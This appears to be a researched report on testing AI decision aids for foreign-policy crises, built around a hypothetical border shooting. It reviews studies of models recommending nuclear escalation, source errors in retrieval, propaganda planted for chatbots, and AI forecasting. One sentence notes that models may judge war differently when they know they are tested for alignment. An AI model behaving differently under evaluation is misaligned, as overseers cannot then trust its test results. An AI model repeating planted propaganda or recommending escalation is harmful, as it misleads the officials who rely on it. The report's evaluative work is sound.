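| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% | −0.5 points |
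| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% | +2.2 points |

Across all models, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. At least four agreed on 67 per cent, so the answers were far from random, but some disagreements were large. On 11 per cent of prompts, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. Much of DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear recommendations came from this inconsistency, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers were to prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

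The country in Actor A's place affected the nuclear-option rate more than the pressure sentences did. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. Seven of the eight models had their highest rate for North Korea, with GLM reaching 55 per cent, while Claude had its highest for Pakistan. The ranking does not separate Western countries from their rivals, since France and Russia were both at about 17 per cent and Britain was slightly above China.

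The sentences about survival and a strategic strike significantly raised the rate for DeepSeek, GPT and GLM. The version with a tactical strike did so only for DeepSeek. The survival sentence never appeared alone, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the strike sentence. Framing can still matter. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models moved towards escalation when the scenario centred on coercion.

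A model's leaning in a crisis was a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the less forceful models on escalation, yet it recommended against arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini rejected them about 70 per cent of the time. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 98.9 per cent of answers. Marenia should therefore test a model on border disputes and not assume that its advice there will be as mild as its advice on trade or treaties.

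Jensen and colleagues ran two checks on the multiple-choice format. Option order had a modest effect on the escalation questions. Without any effect, each of the five positions would have drawn 20 per cent of answers, and the actual shares ranged from 16.5 to 22.7 per cent. The effect was much larger on the arms control questions, where Llama chose the second option 65 per cent of the time. Shuffling the options prevents this tendency from favouring one policy, but the tendency still adds noise to the answers.

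For the "none of the above" check, the team reran one prompt from each of 17 scenarios with all eight models, and the models rejected the listed options in 40 of 136 responses. The two scenario writers then compared each proposed alternative with the original options, without knowing which model had written it. At least one writer matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the answer that model usually gave, and both did so for 20. The team reads this as support for its option lists, which is reasonable for escalation, where models rejected the list in 12 of 64 responses. It is less convincing for arms control, where they rejected it in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Much of diplomacy is conditional cooperation, which a choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves out.

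### An earlier benchmark with a different country pattern

Several of the same researchers had already tested models on foreign policy more broadly. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios, divided equally between escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries in these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. The differences between models were statistically significant only in escalation. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more restrained.

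One published scenario resembles Marenia's problem. Actor A has declared a border treaty void, Actor B considers the matter settled, and the disputed area contains natural resources. The model can advise Actor A to accept B's position or to send forces to occupy the area, but it cannot suggest mediation or a new survey. Leaving out options can affect what a model recommends. In the same benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was restraint, but it mostly recommended a threat when that was available as a third option.

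The 2025 models gave more escalatory advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the two-option scenarios, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and none did so for China, Russia or India. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* later added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and also compared advice to France. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds write in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that all eight models in that study recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

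The nuclear benchmark did not reproduce this pattern. The United States had the lowest average rate of the nine nuclear-armed states, below China and Russia. This newer study used different models and asked about nuclear threats as well as conventional force, so it does not refute the older one. But the claim that "AI is hawkish when it advises Washington" rests on a finding about particular models and questions.

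Even results from a single project can change before publication. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary from May 2026, gave early results from seven models and reported that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10 per cent of the time. The full benchmark puts the rate at 0.75 per cent. The commentary also reported that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to build nuclear weapons, but the full study found no significant difference between any two models on that question.

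### Wording, circumstances and language

Multiple choice makes answers easy to compare but may hide how much they vary. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models write their own recommendations for a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers at a time and compared all 190 pairs. Their software represents each fragment of text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches it with the closest fragment in the other answer, and combines the matches into a similarity score. The inconsistency is 1 minus that score.

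To interpret the scale, the researchers altered sample texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as showing some difference in meaning. All five models varied more than rewording alone would explain. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer proposed talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs. The second proposed a hotline, $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences, and permission for crews to use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia.

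Shrivastava and colleagues found that lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters its answers, reduced inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Even with the temperature at zero, 20 prompts with the same meaning but different wording produced answers that differed in substance. A model at this setting would seem reliable to an official who asked the same question twice, but two officials who phrased the question differently could get different advice. Answers varied less when the prompt described a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses made sense. A narrower question may therefore produce more consistent advice, but that advice may leave out options the official didn't think to ask about.

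The facts that staff choose to include can also shift a model's recommendation. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) cast GPT-4o-mini as a national leader and asked it to score a proposed military intervention from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). He varied seven facts, each with two possible values, across five kinds of conflict. He ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times. The average score was 35. Raising domestic support from 25 to 65 per cent added 26 points, and raising the chance of victory from at most 30 per cent to at least 70 per cent added 23. International condemnation lowered the score by 9 points, and higher civilian deaths lowered it by only 6.

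This ranking deserves some caution because the size of an effect depends on how far apart the two values are. Chupilkin compared up to 5,000 civilian deaths with at least 10,000, so neither version described an intervention that spared civilians. The scores also varied more between runs when support and the chance of victory were high, which were the cases where the model leaned most towards war. In a smaller comparison of five models on one scenario, average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Marenia could run the question with and without the opinion polls to see whether the advice changes.

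Most of these tests used only English, which is a serious gap for a ministry that works in another language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times each. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest for a fictional resource. In one version, Alpha is already winning comfortably and has no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs, but in no Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 53 per cent in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

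Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. With an English prompt, Claude recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the figure was 80 per cent. With an English prompt and no instruction about how to reason, the rate had been 40 per cent, so telling the model to reason in English raised it by 53 points, even though the instruction did not mention war. No pressure sentence in the nuclear benchmark had nearly as large an effect. Ministries often put standing instructions of this sort into a chatbot's setup, and they should test those instructions along with the model.

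The Japanese effect may not carry over to other crises, since Touchent tested only nuclear scenarios. A Claude model translated the prompts, which may have contributed to the effect, although Gemini's similar shift suggests that translation was not the whole cause. Touchent also could not see any hidden reasoning.

### Limits of the tests

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers in the benchmark, but in at least 93 per cent of runs in Touchent's game. The game's prompt ruled out retaliation, did not mention civilians, and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. The benchmark described a political crisis and offered a nuclear threat as a separate option. Because neither figure measures the model's general readiness to recommend a nuclear strike, a ministry needs to test it on scenarios that resemble the ministry's own decisions.

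Real use also differs from both tests because officials ask open questions, add documents, argue with the answers and ask again. A model could pass a multiple-choice test and still describe one side's shooting as "an incident" and the other's as "an attack". *Poli-Bias* (2026) looks for this by swapping the countries in legally identical conflicts and comparing the written analyses on five points: word choice, the seriousness attached to an act, the depth of argument for each side, the legal standards applied, and who gets the blame. Each test covers a single decision, whereas a wargame can follow a model through a crisis as the other side responds.

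Advice that differs between countries may still be sound. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser might reasonably suggest a nuclear threat sooner to Pakistan than to India. In the "none of the above" check, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Calling such differences bias would require a neutral standard, so Jensen and colleagues do not use that term for the country differences they found. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) is an attempt to set one by defining what an unbiased result would be in each experiment. An unbiased result is easiest to define when a scenario is symmetrical. Marenia and Dostan should get the same advice if their forces and claims are equal, but perhaps not if Dostan's army is five times larger.

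The nuclear benchmark has no human baseline, meaning results from people who did the same task. Five diplomats might also disagree on more than half the escalation prompts. The 43 per cent agreement shows that one run is a poor guide to a model, but without a human baseline a ministry can't tell whether the model is less consistent than the staff it would assist. The benchmark also sets no minimum level of consistency, so a ministry has to choose its own, and should do so before it sees the results.

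A model may also behave differently during a test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. Testers can reduce this risk by formatting their scenarios like ordinary staff requests and mixing the two together.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the published tests, and they may favour different countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked each version to choose between the countries in 28 pairs. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted towards the developer's own country or region, and the French model Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French. Two versions built from the same raw model could therefore lean differently. The ministry has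 to rerun its tests whenever a supplier changes the model behind an aid, as Maven's supplier may have to do because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The tests should cover the complete system, with the ministry's own instructions and documents loaded, in the language its staff use.

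## Collecting and summarising the evidence

A ministry's store of diplomatic reports may run to millions of pages, far more than a language model can read at once. The decision aid therefore first searches for passages that look relevant, and the model then writes only from those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

### From the document store to the briefing

On the morning after the shooting, an officer in Marenia's foreign ministry asks the aid what the Dostani brigade is doing near the ford. The software has already split every document in the store into passages of a few hundred words and turned each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It turns the question into a list of numbers too, finds the twenty or so passages with the closest lists, and pastes them into a prompt. The model writes a page from these passages and marks each claim with the passage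 it came from.

The search can't find anything outside the document store, and the summary reads just as smoothly without it. The missing material might include the defence attaché's dawn phone call to his Dostani counterpart, the border guard's paper logbook, or files too secret for the system (StateChat, for example, handles only unclassified material).

The search can also miss documents in the store, because it ranks passages by their resemblance to the question, not their importance. Dostan's August notice may be a two-page form that lists unit numbers and dates but doesn't mention the ford. If it ranks fortieth and the aid uses only the top twenty passages, the notice will be left out and the brigade will seem to have just arrived. Unless the software takes dates into account, a three-year-old report on the brigade's equipment may rank above last week's, and the model may then describe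 the old equipment as current. Kevin Baker believes an outdated record of this sort led to the Minab strike.

Cutting documents into passages can separate a claim from its caveat. An intelligence report might warn on its first page that the source has no direct access to the brigade, and state on its third that the brigade has received bridging equipment. If the search returns only the third page, the model can't include the caveat in its summary. Even when the model has a whole report, it may drop a caveat by shortening "the sergeant said he thought he was on Dostani soil" to "the patrol was on Dostani soil".

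Citations fail in different ways depending on how the aid produces them. A model that writes its own references can invent them. If software limits the model to passages it has retrieved, each reference will point to a real document, but that document may not support the sentence. The citations can also omit sources the model used. The Global Disinformation Index tested two models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and found that one, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to read the text of its answers to work out what it had used.

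### How often the sourcing is wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of sourcing, which the EBU published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, much as an officer might tell a decision aid to answer from the ministry's files. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added slant, and whether they separated opinion from fact.

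BBC/EBU reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by inaccuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. They counted an answer as badly sourced if its source did not support a claim, if it gave no source, or if it was wrong about where something came from. Gemini raised the sourcing average a great deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as reporting, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

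The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 46 per cent of those about why the United States bombed Yemen, and 9 per cent of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The first day after a border shooting is more like the earthquake and the bombing, because facts change by the hour and each side gives its own account.

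The reviewers, who decided what counted as significant, worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The assistants were also improving. Among answers that the BBC reviewed, the share with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent. Companies have since replaced the models of mid-2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45 per cent figure in July 2026.

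A second study measured the accuracy of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of these were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. An officer has to open the source to discover a wrong citation, whereas a missing one is visible in the summary itself.

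News is an imperfect stand-in for diplomatic reporting. A ministry's files contain no radio satire, but they do contain a lot of hearsay from contacts with their own motives, so an AI's error rate on them could be higher or lower than on news. The ministry could measure this by repeating the broadcasters' study with thirty real questions and its own desk officers as reviewers.

### Probability and confidence

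Intelligence services had trouble conveying uncertainty long before they had language models. According to the US National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress told the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use terms from one of two sets.

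| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate are. Because readers confuse it with likelihood, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Marenia's analysts might write: "The brigade is very unlikely to cross the river this week. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies on one intercepted call and three-day-old images."

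An aid could shorten this to "The brigade is unlikely to cross." Dropping "very" moves the estimate from 5–20 per cent to 20–45 per cent. Losing the second sentence is worse because the summary no longer shows how strong the evidence is. If a 10 per cent risk rests on five good sources, the prime minister can reasonably choose now, whereas the same figure from a single phone call is a reason to order new satellite images first.

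Models also interpret probability words a little differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage each of eleven expressions meant, repeated each question ten times, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher percentages. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent among models and 37 per cent among people. People also disagree among themselves about the word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50 per cent, and the directive's list leaves it out.

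Petridis and colleagues tested single words rather than summaries, so their results suggest how an aid might distort a hedge but not how often it does. They also cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. A ministry can avoid much of this distortion by having the software copy the analysts' likelihood and confidence sentences word for word into separate fields, so that the model never paraphrases them.

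### Text planted for models to find

An aid that searches the open web can pick up material that a foreign state planted there to be picked up. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites also called Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year, yet the German broadcaster DW reports that some of its pages have only around 1,000 visitors a month. Analysts therefore suspect that the articles are intended for machines rather than people.

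Planted text can influence a model's answers through its training data or through a live search. The evidence for the training route is strong, but it concerns state-controlled media in general, not Pravda. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave an open model additional training on Chinese state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. They also asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. If Dostan controls its press, Marenia's officers should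 ask questions about Dostan's government in both languages and compare the answers.

Researchers disagree about how much Pravda's flood of articles influences chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in a Harvard journal, objects that Sadeghi and Blachez did not publish all their prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation.

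The Harvard article's own audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The article attributes this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. The test was small, with 13 prompts run on a single day, but *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also found few traces of the network. That study covered five languages and found two links to Pravda sites in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine.

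He found other Russian state-attributed sources in 18 per cent of answers. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for loaded ones, and 24 per cent for demands for evidence to support a fixed view. An officer who asks why Dostan attacked may therefore get different sources from one who asks what happened at the ford.

Later audits had mixed results. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, including answers that attributed the claim or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in roughly 20 per cent of answers, and Mistral in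 roughly 34 per cent. Both rates are well above the Harvard article's 5 per cent, and the choice of topics probably explains much of the difference.

On the first night, the ford is a data void, a subject on which little reliable information is available. GDI tested chatbots on a closely similar question, whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Only Russian state-aligned sources reported that it had, and GDI treats the claim as false. Mistral received the question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, which is the sort of answer a prime minister needs.

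An aid could also decline to answer when its sources are poor, but chatbots now rarely do. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of questions chatbots left unanswered fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained web search. Over the same period, their rate of repeating false claims rose from 18 to 35 per cent.

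Blocking known propaganda sites only partly works. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which removed almost all of them from the search results. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13 out of 34, too few to show a difference). *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. Coders for the study read 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of those that supported Russian propaganda, because such content also appears on mainstream sites. Some of it may have been put there deliberately. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos warns of false material placed on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable.

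### Checking the briefing on the ford

Before opening the aid's briefing, the officer should list what a complete one would contain: the patrol log, Dostan's account, both maps, any notice of the exercise, and the people who use the crossings. The list should come first because a well-written briefing looks complete even when it leaves facts out. If anything on the list is missing from the briefing, the officer should search again, in Dostani as well as Marenian, and then call the embassy or the border guard.

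The officer then dates every source twice, once for the document and once for the events or conditions it describes. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should likewise describe a source's age, whether it is still current, and the possibility of deception.

| Source | Date of the document | Date of what it describes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marenian map | Last year | A survey from before the flood | Cannot show where the river runs now |
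| Sergeant's statement | This morning | Last night | Recent, but he gave it in captivity |
| Report on bridging equipment | This week | An inspection three years ago | Says little about the brigade today |
| Six Dostani news stories | Today | Last night | All copy one ministry statement, so they count as one source |

The news stories show why the officer also has to trace claims to their origin, even when the text names a familiar source. When NPR's testers asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added a caution, but not until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

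Opening every citation may take too long, so the officer can check a sample. Suppose the briefing has 40 citations and 10 per cent of them, or four, do not support their sentences. If the officer opens *n* citations at random, the chance of missing all four is

(40 − *n*)(39 − *n*)(38 − *n*)(37 − *n*) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37).

Five checks find at least one bad citation 43 per cent of the time, and ten checks do so 70 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent takes 17 checks, and 21 checks give about 96 per cent. At three minutes each, 17 checks take 51 minutes, which Marenia has time for before the evening's decision.

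The sample has to be random, since a tired reader will otherwise open the first few links and stop. The officer also checks every claim that could change the decision, such as who crossed first. For each citation, the officer compares both the facts and the wording with the source, looking for a "very" or a "low confidence" that is missing from the briefing. One bad citation is reason enough to open all 40. A clean sample does not prove that the rest are sound, because if only one of the 40 citations is wrong, 17 random checks will miss it more often than not.

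## Forecasting what other states will do

A briefing with sound citations covers only what has already happened. Marenia's prime minister also needs a forecast of what Dostan's brigade is likely to do next, expressed as a probability. People can check the forecast afterwards only if the question is precise enough to have an indisputable answer. "Will Dostan escalate?" is too vague, and a much better question is "Will fifty or more Dostani soldiers be inside Marenia within seven days, by the border guard's count?", provided the forecast also specifies which map to use, since the two governments disagree about where the border is.

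Experts had a poor forecasting record long before AI. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected testable predictions from political and economic specialists from the 1980s onwards and found that they barely beat random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better and called them superforecasters, who are now the usual human baseline for AI.

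### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Marenia's decision aid gives a 70 per cent chance that the brigade will go home on schedule. If the brigade does, the forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays, the forecast scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) compares forecasters with the benchmark of answering 50 per cent to every question, which always scores 0.25.

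Squaring the error penalises overconfidence. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who reports 70 per cent can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who reports 90 per cent to sound decisive can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than answering 50 per cent every time.

Good calibration, where events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, is necessary but not enough. Suppose there are 100 military exercises near Marenia's borders, and five turn into incursions. An analyst who says 5 per cent every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.048, but gives the prime minister no idea which exercises to worry about. A second analyst gives 40 per cent to ten exercises, four of which become incursions, and 1 per cent to the other ninety, one of which does. This analyst's score is only slightly better, at 0.034, but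 Marenia could use these forecasts to decide which exercises to watch by satellite.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. One of the strongest, from the company Cassi, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent reports, filters them for relevance and date, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final number. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that adds a statistical correction because language models tend to hedge towards 50 per cent. For example, if events that a model gives a 60 per cent chance happen 75 per cent of the time, software can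 raise its future forecasts of 60 per cent to 75.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete with ten professional forecasters. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, which rules out outcome leakage (knowledge of the result reaching the model), and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule instead of the Brier score. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

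| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points between two equally skilled teams about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Pooling bots helped only when the bots were good, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

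An AI system from the company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which people and machines enter together, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports the first AI victory that September. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he has also changed his view, having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

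ForecastBench, a benchmark from Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. Its index is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 50 per cent. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The superforecasters' figure corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, the same as giving a 69 per cent chance to every event that happened and 31 per cent to every event that didn't. These figures are comparable only with others from the same date. *The copier line* reports that rescaling once lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points in four months, while their underlying score stayed the same.

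The human forecasts in this comparison are also old, since the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty by a method that it concedes "grows less reliable over time". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their answers. The company has an obvious interest, and its claim that Metaculus's professionals win every season by a large margin does not fit the 2026 results. It also objects to the questions themselves, and that objection is harder to dismiss.

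ForecastBench tests forecasters on "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and counts of conflict events, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and that Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions by July. The institute considers the market result more significant because those questions often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, require little judgement, and that few resemble the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring.

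A system can also do well on market questions by copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster that does worse than the market can still add useful information. Flahavan reports that Bridgewater's system, on its own, did worse than the price on the harder markets, but that combining its forecast with the price beat the price alone. Nobody trades on what will happen at the ford, so Marenia's aid would have no price to copy or improve on.

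None of these headline scores isolates geopolitics. Metaculus lists it as one of seventeen categories, alongside sport and cryptocurrencies, but gives no separate score for it. Results by question type offer some indirect evidence. In spring 2026 the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, the form a question about an invasion would take. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. These results suggest that the best AI forecasters equal professionals on a broad mixture of short-term questions. Their performance on geopolitics is probably close to that of professionals, but it has not been measured.

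A ministry's chatbot is a general-purpose model, not one of those specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple Metaculus bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among the 54 most active entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup. Its prompt asks for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario for "no" and one for "yes", and then a probability. The gap may not last long, since Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

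### People forecasting with an AI assistant

Governments are more likely to give analysts an AI forecaster than to replace them with one. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this arrangement, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and a second group's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both newer assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent over the control group.

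Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question produced an extreme result. Without it, the improvement was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the bad one, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. People may have benefited from the background information or from having to question a numerical forecast, whatever its quality.

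In 2024, models forecast less well than skilled people, so an assistant and a person could each correct the other. Now that the best systems equal professionals, it is less clear whether an analyst who adjusts a system's forecast makes it better or worse. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with a 2026 system. Good Judgment says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its client work, where it keeps people involved, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

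Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI predict the future* describes research by Tetlock and others in which the combined forecasts of several models matched a human crowd's in accuracy. In a second part of that research, two models forecast better after seeing the crowd's median answer, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Marenia's analysts could therefore write down their own probabilities before seeing the aid's, then average the two. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) instead presents expert, public and AI forecasts side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning attached.

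Another reason to keep people forecasting, according to Harford, is that a planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through what might happen. An official who only presses a button to get a forecast misses that. If the brigade does something no one assigned a probability to, the people who argued over the forecast will understand the situation better than those who were only given a number.

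### Statistical conflict models

Some early-warning systems use neither language models nor human judgement. ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts monthly deaths from conflicts involving a state, up to three years ahead. It makes forecasts for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres across. Its models learn from records of past violence and from data on politics, economies and populations. A model of the same general type produced Germany's quarterly list of countries at risk.

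Such models are good at predicting that violence will continue, because fighting in one month is a strong sign of fighting in the next. They are much worse at predicting a first outbreak in a peaceful country, a sudden surge, or when either will happen. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh 2022) addresses first outbreaks, using topics from more than four million newspaper articles to detect tension before anyone has died. The topics improved predictions, but the low baseline risk in peaceful countries remained an obstacle.

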